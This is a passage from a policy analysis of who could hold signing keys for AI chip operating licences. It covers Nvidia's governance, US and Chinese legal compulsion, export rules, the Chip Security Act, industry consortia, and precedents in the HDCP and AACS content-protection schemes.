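A foreign government that wanted an authorization key, or wanted its holder to keep signing authorizations, could target the company's staff instead of its computers. Nvidia's board has already appointed a committee of independent directors to investigate reports that a foreign intelligence effort targeted Huang. When Nvidia announced his return, it said the inquiry would continue, but that after hearing from senior US officials, the board was confident that reinstating him posed no national security risk.

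The reports concern Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. China denies that she is a spy, according to Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12 hours*, and Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was one and gave her no confidential information. Meeks said Jensen Huang had testified that he left his phone and other devices in a room with her but had no reason to think anyone had touched them. None of this shows that China gained any influence over Nvidia.

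Whether or not the allegations are true, no chief executive of a key holder should be able to order a signature or reach the key alone. A company could set up an internal quorum, with several vetted employees needed for each signature, and record every instruction the signing team receives. It would also need to stop executives from using disappearing messages. Huang told the House committees that he had regularly deleted his correspondence on messaging apps and would now keep it.

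### Liability and reputation

Companies sometimes turn down profitable business, partly because legal penalties can wipe out the profit. US export law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, and prison for people who break it wilfully. But actual penalties can be small compared with the revenue of a company like Nvidia. In 2023 the Commerce Department imposed its largest penalty of that kind up to then, fining the hard-drive maker Seagate $300 million for supplying Huawei. Nvidia's data centre business took in that much every seven and a half hours in the July quarter.

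Liability for an AI catastrophe would also have a ceiling, because a bankrupt company can't pay any more. Suppose that halting the chips would cost a company 10% of its value, that a catastrophe would bankrupt it, and that a halt would remove the risk entirely. If p is the chance of catastrophe without a halt, then the company, counting only its own losses, would gain by halting only if

p × 100% > 10%,

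so only if the chance were above one in ten. A public body might count everyone's losses. If it thought the catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm as the halt, it would stop the chips at any chance above 1%. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, since an insurer could raise its price long before the danger reached 10%, though no insurer could cover the worst outcomes.

The risk of being sued would probably push a key holder towards signing. A customer whose chips stopped by mistake would know whom to sue and could add up its losses, whereas the victims of a catastrophe would have to prove that the key holder's failure to refuse had caused it. US banks have a similar conflict of interest, because they earn money from customers whom they must also report for suspected money laundering. The law protects them from being sued for making reports and punishes them for failing to. Even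 so, TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and paid about $3 billion after years of weak controls. A company holding a key would need at least the same protection for refusals made in good faith.

Concern for reputation also creates incentives in both directions. S&P Global Ratings has warned that it may lower Nvidia's credit rating, and that the cut could be larger if investigations suggested damage to the company's reputation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. This gives Nvidia a financial reason to be careful about smuggling. But S&P also cited stricter export controls, so Nvidia's creditors worry about lost sales as well as scandal. After Huang's reinstatement, President Trump told CNBC that the board had been easy to convince once the share price started to fall. Huang denies that Trump pressured the board. But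 if Trump is right about the share price, a board that gave way after 11 days of falling prices would find it very hard to hold out through a pause of a year or two.

### Nvidia's new compliance posts

Nvidia has responded to the smuggling cases by changing its management. Before Huang's return, its board formed a National Security and Export Control Committee made up only of independent directors. On 30 November, the company announced a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president for national security, whose team will include people with government experience.

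The compliance officer's independence seems to have shrunk within a week. On 23 November, Nvidia said the officer would report to a committee of the board. On 30 November, it said the officer would report to both Huang and the board, according to Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles*. The chief security officer will report to Huang. An officer who reports to the chief executive can get things done faster, but may find it harder to stop a sale the chief executive wants. TechRadar noted that Nvidia has not said what will happen to a cloud firm that refuses to install Fleet Intelligence.

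These posts exist to make sure that customers are allowed to buy chips, not to decide when chips should stop. Nvidia says that Congress and the administration should determine which chips may be exported to countries of concern, and how many. This is close to Petrie's view that companies should carry out such decisions but not make them, although Nvidia also lobbies the people who make them.

Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the Senate hearing, asked whether companies could be "entrusted with America's most sensitive technology without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A company that wanted a key could partly answer him by giving control of it to a unit whose head can't be dismissed by the chief executive and isn't paid according to sales or the share price. Outside auditors would need to see every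 request the unit approved or refused, including those the sales department had asked about.

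## Check how far governments can force a company's hand

A signing unit that the chief executive can't overrule would still have to obey the law. The company's home government can give it orders that managers and shareholders can't cancel, and other governments can put pressure on it wherever it has staff, customers or servers. A government might want the key holder to sign a permission it would otherwise withhold, refuse one it would otherwise grant, or keep either decision secret.

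### What American law can require

US governments have used export controls more than any other power they hold over chipmakers. The Commerce Department can allow or block exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires that company to get a licence for the products or customers the letter names. Nvidia received such a notice in April 2025 for the H20, a chip it had designed to stay within the limits on sales to China. It stopped shipping the chip and took a $4.5 billion charge. In July the government agreed to let sales resume, and in August President Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15% of the revenue, so the permission had become something to bargain over.

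Export law could cover the signature as well as the chip. In May 2019 the US put Huawei on a list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Google had to stop supplying its apps for new Huawei phones, but it kept updating existing phones under a temporary exemption that lapsed in August 2020. The Commerce Department could similarly require a licence to send a signed firmware file to a foreign data centre. It is less clear whether a weekly permission of a few hundred bytes would count as software or technology.

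Sanctions target people and organisations rather than products. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the US president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and forbid Americans to do business with named foreigners. A US company that issues chip-specific licences would then have to refuse them to those foreigners.

It is harder for the US government to make a company sign. The closest test came in February 2016, when a federal magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI open the work iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. His employer, the county, owned the phone and agreed to the search. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of the phone's software without the limits on guessing the passcode. Only Apple could do this, because the phone would load only software that Apple had signed. Apple challenged the order in court,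 but late in March the government said it had opened the phone another way and dropped the case. A magistrate in New York had meanwhile rejected a similar request, and no higher court has settled the point. The order would have covered one phone, but the legal theory would apply equally to a chipmaker's firmware signing key.

The US government has forced a company to hand over the key itself. In 2013 the FBI wanted to read the traffic of one user of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, and a court ordered the owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the private key that protected all its users. He complied after the court began fining him $5,000 a day, then closed the service. A secrecy order prevented him from telling his customers why. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014 without deciding whether the government had been entitled to the key, because he had not raised his main objections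 in time. A company can avoid having to hand over its key by generating it inside a device that never releases it, but a court could still order the company to use the device.

The FBI and the foreign intelligence court can attach secrecy to other demands too, and a company usually has to stay quiet while it challenges one. Secrecy would hide a signature better than a refusal, because a customer whose chips have stopped knows that someone refused, even if nobody may say why. A secret signature for a favoured customer leaves no such trace, unless chips accept only signatures that appear in a public log.

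The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress must periodically renew, lets the president make companies fill government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities. The proposal to have Nvidia build licence mechanisms under a defence contract relies on it. Government lawyers might argue that a signature is a service that national defence needs. The company could reply that the Act sets the order in which it fills contracts and doesn't oblige it to make something it has never sold. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to lift two restrictions on military use of its models. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk instead, so no court ruled on the question.

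Courts sometimes stop presidents from taking control of companies. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not given him that power.

None of these tools gives a president an obvious way to halt AI chips that American companies run at home for American customers. Some lawmakers have proposed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to throttle or shut down models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026). The bill is not law, and it covers models, not chips. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it might find paying the fine for a while cheaper than obeying.

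For now, the US government could use a company's key against foreign customers much more easily than against domestic ones. Buterin designed his weekly signature to prevent such selective use.

### What Chinese law can require

Chinese law is vaguer and probably reaches further. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep secret what they learn of it. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since the same year, requires network operators to give technical help to the police and state security bodies. Under either law, officials could ask a Chinese company to sign a permission or firmware and tell nobody.

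Huawei denies that these laws could force it to plant a backdoor, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2019 that he would refuse such a request. A legal opinion that Huawei commissioned supported its reading, but some scholars of Chinese law disputed it. The wording of the laws may matter less than whether a company can successfully challenge the government in court. Apple could refuse publicly, hire lawyers and reasonably hope to win, whereas no Chinese company is known to have won against the security services this way.

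China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 also forbids organisations and individuals to carry out foreign states' discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and lets the victims sue. If a foreign government told Huawei to withhold licences from a Chinese AI laboratory, Huawei could break Chinese law by complying. A pause that applied equally to every country would be easier to defend, but Chinese officials would decide whether it was discriminatory.

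The table applies these laws to a company that holds an authorization key. Most entries are inferences, because there has not yet been such a company for a government to command.

| Legal tool | Could it make the company sign? | Could it make the company refuse? | Could it keep the company silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | No | Yes, for foreign customers | Not usually; Nvidia disclosed the H20 notice within a week |
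| US sanctions | No | Yes, for named foreigners | No |
| US court orders | Unsettled since the Apple case | Yes, if some law supports the order | Yes, at least for a time |
| Defense Production Act | Unsettled | Only indirectly, by putting government orders first | No |
| Chinese intelligence and security laws | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | In effect, when a foreign order is the reason for refusing | No | No |

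### Microsoft, the prosecutor and the refinery

Companies often act before anyone tests the law. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the ICC as an institution and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. This account leaves open whether Microsoft or the court took the final step. Either way, an American order against one man had cut him off from an American company's service in another country. The ICC later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German product, according to press reports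 in autumn 2025.

Microsoft's dispute with Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, shows that pressure on a company can come from governments other than its own. The European Union sanctioned Nayara, which is 49% owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. A few days later, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither US nor Indian law required this and that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of the European rules. Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month.

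No government is known to have ordered Microsoft to disconnect Nayara. A company that sells everywhere has reason to interpret sanctions broadly, because the risk of a European penalty outweighs one refiner's business. A company holding an authorization key would have the same reason. Nayara was without its services for about a week, which is as long as one of Buterin's signatures lasts. With weekly, chip-specific licences, a similar mistake could idle a customer's whole data centre before a court had considered the complaint. Licences lasting several months, or a rule keeping disputed licences valid until a court decides, would reduce the harm but also delay the effect of justified refusals.

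### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, said it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 chip. The US had just agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in China again. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that any H20 contained tracking or remote-shutdown technology.

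Nvidia immediately denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later it gave its reasons in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where it wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." The denial was evidently meant for Beijing and the "should not" for Washington, where, according to Nvidia, some "pundits and policymakers" wanted hardware controls that could disable GPUs remotely without the user's knowledge or consent.

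Nvidia's main argument is that a built-in control is a single point of failure, because whoever finds or steals the way to use it can turn it against every chip. It contrasts this with "defense in depth", which means layering safeguards so that no one weakness can bring down a system. It points out that its GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems. It adds that industry and governments rushed to remove the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in ordinary processors, and that nobody should now create such weaknesses on purpose.

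Some of this applies more to a remote off-switch than to an operating licence. An attacker who learns a secret shutdown command could use it to stop chips. A licence needs no incoming command and can be entirely public. CNAS made a similar point in 2024, arguing that its mechanisms required neither secret monitoring nor backdoors. Someone who stole an authorization key could keep chips running but could not use it to switch them off.

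Nvidia's objection is stronger when applied to the failures that a licence introduces. Someone who destroyed the signers' keys, or kept the signers from working for a week, could stop every chip that depended on them, including chips that hospitals use. Spreading the keys among several signers with a suitable quorum reduces the danger. Each of Nvidia's chips already has a single point of failure, the firmware signing key.

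Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The government kept copies of the chips' keys so that it could listen in with legal authority. Each call began with a block of data that identified the chip and carried the call's key in a form the government could recover. The receiving chip tested the block with a 16-bit checksum, a number that can take only

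2¹⁶ = 65,536

values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could send random blocks until one happened to pass, after about 65,536 attempts on average. The call then went ahead with strong encryption, and the block was useless to the government.

Clipper supports part of Nvidia's case. The design was secret, outsiders found the flaw in a year, and few people bought the product because they didn't trust it. But Blaze's attack let users escape the government's control without letting criminals in. That is a warning to anyone designing a licence check, because the most likely attacker is the chip's owner. Clipper also had a different purpose, which put the privacy of calls at risk, while an operating licence gives its signer no access to the customer's data.

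Nvidia also objects to kill switches on grounds of consent. It accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone because they are optional and the user controls them. It compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. An operating licence might reassure a buyer even less, because the dealer would have to act every week to let the car move. A customer who had read about the licence before buying would have consented in a sense, but would have few alternatives in a market with one dominant seller.

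Nvidia's statement describes its present chips and policy. It doesn't cover what the company would do if US law required a licence check, and no company could promise to break the law. Chinese officials therefore had reason to worry even if they fully believed the denial. They may also have wanted an excuse to steer buyers towards Chinese chips. Within weeks, according to press reports, they were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

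China influenced an American chipmaker without legal power over its headquarters. Nvidia wanted Chinese customers, which gave it a reason to say publicly that it would not build what some American lawmakers wanted.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued a rule against this. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to BIS (2026). In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the American law firm WilmerHale interpreted this unusual attribution as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing the rule.

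The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or certain other countries. A chip's score is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores

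989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

and the threshold is about 760 H100s. A provider can't get under the limit by dividing a customer's work among linked sites, because the rule adds them together, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

The US now claims authority over how people use chips after the sale, which is the important change for a would-be key holder. A data centre that already has its chips may need new American permission if it starts serving restricted customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that already provide "significant" computing to such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. This resembles an operating licence, but the chips would keep running without it and the penalties would come later.

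The rule also requires an exporter to find out whether the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. A chipmaker that wants to keep selling abroad therefore has a strong reason to demand more information from its customers, even though the rule doesn't specify how.

On 30 November, 11 days after the rule took effect, Nvidia said it would require some foreign AI cloud providers to use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. CBS News reports that one purpose is to verify, for Commerce Department audits, which chips the providers have and where the chips are. In its 2025 statement, Nvidia had defended monitoring software on the grounds that it worked with the user's knowledge and consent. These providers will know about the monitoring, but they may lose their chip supply if they refuse it.

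The government's legal position is weaker than Nvidia's compliance suggests. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore considers it uncertain whether BIS can impose every part of the rule. Nvidia warned in July that the proposal could have a material effect on its business, yet it is carrying out the rule and says it supports a law that would give the rule a firm legal basis.

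Nvidia may have judged the rule sensible, or it may have wanted goodwill in the week its chief executive faced three congressional committees. Either way, the US got a chipmaker to collect evidence for it without a court order. A company that regularly needs export licences will seldom sue the agency that grants them. Anyone assessing a potential key holder should ask what its home state could deny it, as well as what that state could order it to do.

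### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require tracking of exported chips. Eight members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The May 2025 version required chipmakers to build location verification into chips before exporting them.

Congress has since loosened the requirement. An August 2025 amendment (House Rules Committee, 2025) gave Commerce a year to require "a chip security mechanism that permits location verification". The version that went through committee in March 2026 instead calls for reliably verifying, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether a chip has been illegally diverted. It lets periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site count as a mechanism. Commerce would choose the mechanism, so exporters might comply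 without changing their chips.

Rehman (2026) quotes and criticises that text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. She says she has no legal training, but her main objection is practical. Merely "periodic" inspections may be predictable, and a smuggler who knows the date can put the missing chips back, or borrow others, before the inspectors come. She also thinks a year is too long to give Commerce to act.

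Growing evidence has weakened the trade association's claim that chip tracking might be infeasible. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100. Google was already tracking the location of its own AI chips in 2025, according to two people who spoke to Reuters.

None of these versions of the Act would require a chip to stop working, so the Act would not create an authorization key. If a chip turned up in the wrong country, or the chipmaker suspected it had been diverted, the chipmaker would have to notify the government. Officials would then have to find the chip or punish the people who moved it. The Act would give the government a better idea of where chips were, which anyone issuing chip-specific licences would need to know.

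The bill is close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Its progress in 2026 went as follows:

- On 26 March the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it, as the committee announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).
- On 22 July the House passed its own version of the defence bill by 219 to 206. The Senate had failed eight days earlier to open debate on its version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.
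- By 11 November the Senate's draft included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports.
- On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that the three bills needed to go into the final text.

Bloomberg's report of the final approval relies on anonymous sources (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had not released the text of the defence bill, which both chambers still have to pass and the president has to sign. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to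 sign "almost anything" in this one because he wants the military spending. In the same report, an AI safety advocate put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing at up to 65%. He probably didn't know about Scott's decision, which would justify a higher figure. But Nvidia successfully lobbied for the removal of a different chip measure from last year's bill, and Trump has not publicly endorsed this year's measures.

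### Foster's plan for a licence

In May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster was preparing a bill to track exported chips and to keep them from starting up if they lacked a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers only the tracking.

Foster plans to return to the other aim in 2027. His new bill would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The article summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review. He had not published the bill's text as of early December 2026. The new Congress meets on 3 January with a Democratic majority in the House, which should make it easier for Foster, a Democrat, to get a hearing. Trump could still veto the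 bill, and Nvidia has publicly opposed anything it would regard as a kill switch.

Much would depend on details Foster has not announced. If "connect" means joining a data centre's network, an owner might still run small jobs on unconnected machines. If a chip checks its licence only once, the licence could stop a smuggler from setting up a stolen chip but could not support a pause, because chips already running would have nothing to renew. A licence for exported chips alone would leave out most of the compute in the US, where a runaway AI system could easily begin.

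The bill would also have to name a signer. If Commerce signed, Nvidia could provide the technical service and Commerce would be the official key holder. If Nvidia signed on Commerce's instructions, it would hold the key but have no discretion over its use. Either way, little would change for a customer in France or India, since both the signer and the firmware would be under American authority. Foreign governments would notice, as China's did when the idea was only a proposal.

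### One home state, one signer

Companies that share a home state can come under the same pressure on the same day, so a panel of companies can have fewer independent members than it appears to. An assessor should count companies from the same state as one signer when judging the risk of compulsion.

Suppose that n companies hold keys, that chips need k signatures, and that m of the companies have the same home state. If that state can press all m at once, it can keep the chips running by itself when

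m ≥ k,

and it can stop them by itself when

m ≥ n − k + 1.

A panel of the five largest chip designers would have four members based in the US (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) and one in China (Huawei).

| Rule | What the US could do alone | What China could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | Keep chips running or stop them | Nothing |
| 4-of-5 | Keep chips running or stop them | Nothing |
| 5-of-5 | Stop them | Stop them |

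A 3-of-5 rule gives all the power to Washington, even though it looks balanced. Huawei's key matters only if every company must sign, in which case China has a veto.

Shared legal pressure can greatly increase the risk that a government forces several companies to sign. A government with a hypothetical 10% chance of forcing any given company to sign would have a 0.1% chance of forcing three particular companies to do so if the attempts were independent. If the companies gave way together, because the same law and threat applied to each, its chance would be 10%.

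For no state to be able to do either thing alone, the number of signatures has to satisfy

m < k ≤ n − m

for the state with the most companies. That is possible only if n is more than twice m. With four American companies, the panel would need at least nine members and a 5-of-9 rule, and no other state could be home to more than four. It would be simpler to give the four companies one key between them. Three keys from three different states would then be enough, under a 2-of-3 rule.

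It is hard to find members who are independent of the US, because its influence extends to foreign companies. Under the November rule, chip factories and packaging firms anywhere need a US licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the designer. Holland & Knight notes that designers with headquarters in Israel, a close US ally, can't qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Another bill in the defence package, the Match Act, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. A Dutch or Japanese company would still be useful on a panel, but less so than a fully independent signer.

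Some companies are subject to pressure from two governments. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. If Nexperia had held an authorization key, either government could have disrupted the company's use of it, and neither could have relied on the company.

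The count also applies to the firmware signing keys, which matter more than seats on a panel as long as one company can change the licence check alone. On the earlier shipment figures, the four American designers supply about 97% of new AI compute. The US government is therefore best placed to obtain a secret exemption for its own military, if a court or an emergency law supports the request or a company agrees to it.

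China could demand the same of Huawei, and it would probably meet less resistance in court. Adding Alibaba or another Chinese chip designer to the panel would give China more keys without adding an independent signer. For now, Huawei's share of new compute is too small for China to prevent a 90% cut by keeping Huawei's chips on. Restrictions that push Chinese buyers from Nvidia to Huawei will tend to raise that share, and if it passes 10%, a 90% cut will require China's agreement.

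Companies from the same country are still separate in other respects. A hacker who steals Google's key hasn't stolen AMD's, and one company may challenge in court an order that another obeys. A panel therefore needs to count its signers by company for theft and mistakes, and by home state for compulsion. The five designers would count as five signers by company and two by home state.

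## Check whether an industry consortium would do better than a single company

Companies that don't trust one another with an authorization key could give it to a joint body and vote on when to sign, so that no chief executive could use the key alone. But the members would share many of the interests that make a single company a questionable key holder, and competition law treats a joint refusal to sign more harshly than one company's refusal.

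### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the best-known joint body of AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to its *Publications* page. It is a non-profit that does not lobby, organized under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce rather than charities. Member firms fund it through fees and their representatives oversee it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

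The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, each from a different firm and most in policy jobs. All six firms have their headquarters in the US, though Google's board member comes from its London subsidiary, Google DeepMind. The US government could therefore pressure all six firms, so the Forum would resist government pressure no better than a single signer.

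No independent chipmaker belongs to the consortium. Two members, Google and Amazon, design AI chips, but Nvidia, which ships most new AI compute, has not joined, and neither has AMD. Members must show that they can develop frontier AI models or deploy them at scale, so a company that only designed chips could not join. Nvidia also makes AI models, so it might qualify if it applied.

The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 revenue would barely cover the smallest version of the landmark network for checking chip locations, which would cost $2.5 million a year. The members could easily pay more, but the Forum would have to build a secure signing operation from scratch.

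The Frontier Model Forum now mostly does research and publishing. It writes guidance on testing dangerous capabilities, manages a $12 million fund for safety research and has proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* is open for outside comments until 21 December 2026.

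The activity most relevant to a key holder is information-sharing. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement covering three subjects, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out:

- vulnerabilities in AI models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", including help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to act autonomously

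In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to improve their safeguards. The Forum plans to try the arrangement with AI companies outside its membership. It published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the members shared or whether any delayed a model as a result.

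This channel could carry some of the evidence needed to decide on a soft pause, but a member that saw warning signs in its own model could choose not to report them without breaking a rule.

The Forum holds no authorization key and doesn't control chip firmware. It can't order its members to do anything, and no government or other outside body has given it authority over AI. When the Forum launched, Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, called it mostly symbolic because no government could enforce its rules. Governments still can't enforce them, though members now do some practical work together by sharing information.

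No one appears to have seriously proposed the Forum as a key holder. Buterin suggests international bodies, CNAS suggests a manufacturer or regulator, and Aarne and Petrie mostly suggest states. The Forum's publications up to July 2026 include a brief on measuring training compute but none devoted to chip licences. Anyone who wants the Forum to hold a key would first have to persuade it to admit chipmakers and accept binding rules.

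### Intel's keys for its rivals' products

Industry bodies have held keys for competing companies before, to stop people copying films. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on its way from a player or computer to a screen. Intel developed it, and its subsidiary Digital Content Protection LLC issues the keys. Nvidia and AMD compete with Intel in graphics chips, but their products need these keys to send protected video to a screen.

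In this case a single chipmaker, rather than a consortium, holds keys for its rivals. The arrangement has worked commercially for more than 20 years, and there is no well-known case of Intel using the keys to hold back a competitor. The subsidiary's power comes from contracts, because manufacturers must accept its rules to get keys. It can also put a misused device on a revocation list, which new discs carry to players.

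The weakness was in the mathematics. In the original HDCP, every device's keys came from one secret table with 40 rows and 40 columns of numbers. A version with three rows and columns works the same way:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The licensing body assigns the player columns 1 and 2, adds the two numbers in each row, and stores the sums, 9, 11 and 4, in the player as its private keys. The screen gets columns 2 and 3, so its keys are 8, 7 and 9. When someone connects the two devices, each sends the other its column numbers. The player adds its second and third keys, 11 + 4 = 15, and the screen adds its first and second, 8 + 7 = 15. They now share a secret that was never sent over the cable. This works because the table is the same read by rows or by columns.

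Unfortunately, anyone can reverse the addition. Suppose an attacker takes apart the player, the screen and a third device with columns 1 and 3, whose keys are 3, 10 and 7. Adding the third device's keys to the player's and subtracting the screen's gives

9 + 3 − 8 = 4, 11 + 10 − 7 = 14, 4 + 7 − 9 = 2.

Halving each gives 2, 7 and 1, the first column of the secret table. The same method recovers the other columns. In 2001 five researchers, including David Wagner of Berkeley, showed that the keys from about 40 devices would be enough to recover the real system's secret table.

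In September 2010 someone anonymously published the master key, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Nobody has shown publicly whether it came from dismantled devices or from an insider. The leak let anyone generate keys for a new device, so revoking individual devices became pointless, and the screens already in people's homes could not switch to a new system.

An operating licence that chips checked with a public key would not have this flaw. Later versions of HDCP moved to signed certificates for the same reason, and no theft of their root signing key has come to light. The 2010 leak is therefore stronger evidence against a bad design than against Intel as a key holder. But researchers had warned about the design nine years earlier, and the company had already sold too many devices to withdraw it. A badly designed licence check in AI chips would be hard to withdraw for the same reason.

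### How AACS cuts off a player

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects films on Blu-ray discs, is a closer match for a consortium. IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Panasonic, Sony, Toshiba, Disney and Warner Bros. founded its licensing body. Sony backed Blu-ray and Toshiba backed HD DVD, so the backers of two competing formats depended on the same body for keys. Five of the eight founders were American and three were Japanese, which made the body more international than the Frontier Model Forum.

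AACS can exclude a single player without contacting any of the others. Imagine eight players, numbered 1 to 8. Each stores one key for itself, one that it shares with its neighbour, one for its group of four and one for all eight. A normal disc contains the film's key locked with the key for all eight. If hackers break into player 3 and publish its keys, the body changes how manufacturers make new discs:

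1. They lock the film's key with the key shared by players 1 and 2.
2. They lock another copy with player 4's own key.
3. They lock a third copy with the key for players 5 to 8.

Player 3 has none of those keys, so it can't play the new discs. The real system uses a more compact version of this idea.

The same method could turn a worldwide weekly permission into one that excludes particular chips. Excluding one of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would take about 25 locked copies of the permission, because doubling 25 times from one exceeds that number. Unlike a signed licence, this method would require secret keys in every chip, which an owner might extract.

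AACS had to use its method in 2007, after hackers extracted keys from software players and published one that opened every disc then on sale. The licensing body withdrew the affected players' keys, and Corel gave users of its WinDVD player an update with new ones. Hackers claimed to have taken the next key from a preview disc about a week before discs with the new protection were due in shops in late May.

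So rivals can agree to cut off a product and do it within months. But this case was easy for them because Corel was not a founder, its customers got a free replacement, and every founder gained from protecting films. In a soft pause, the members would be switching off their own products, with no replacement for a year or more. Discs people already owned also kept playing, whereas AI chips would stop when their licences expired.

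### Joint refusals and antitrust law

A company that stops signing licences on its own probably faces less legal risk in the US than several companies that agree to stop. Antitrust law generally lets a company choose whom to supply, although one as dominant as Nvidia could face a claim of abusing a monopoly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and an agreement to stop signing would be an agreement to withhold compute.

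Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts judge such agreements in two ways. They treat some, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", regardless of their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm thinks a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, and that a safety argument probably wouldn't save it if the court called it a "naked" restraint.

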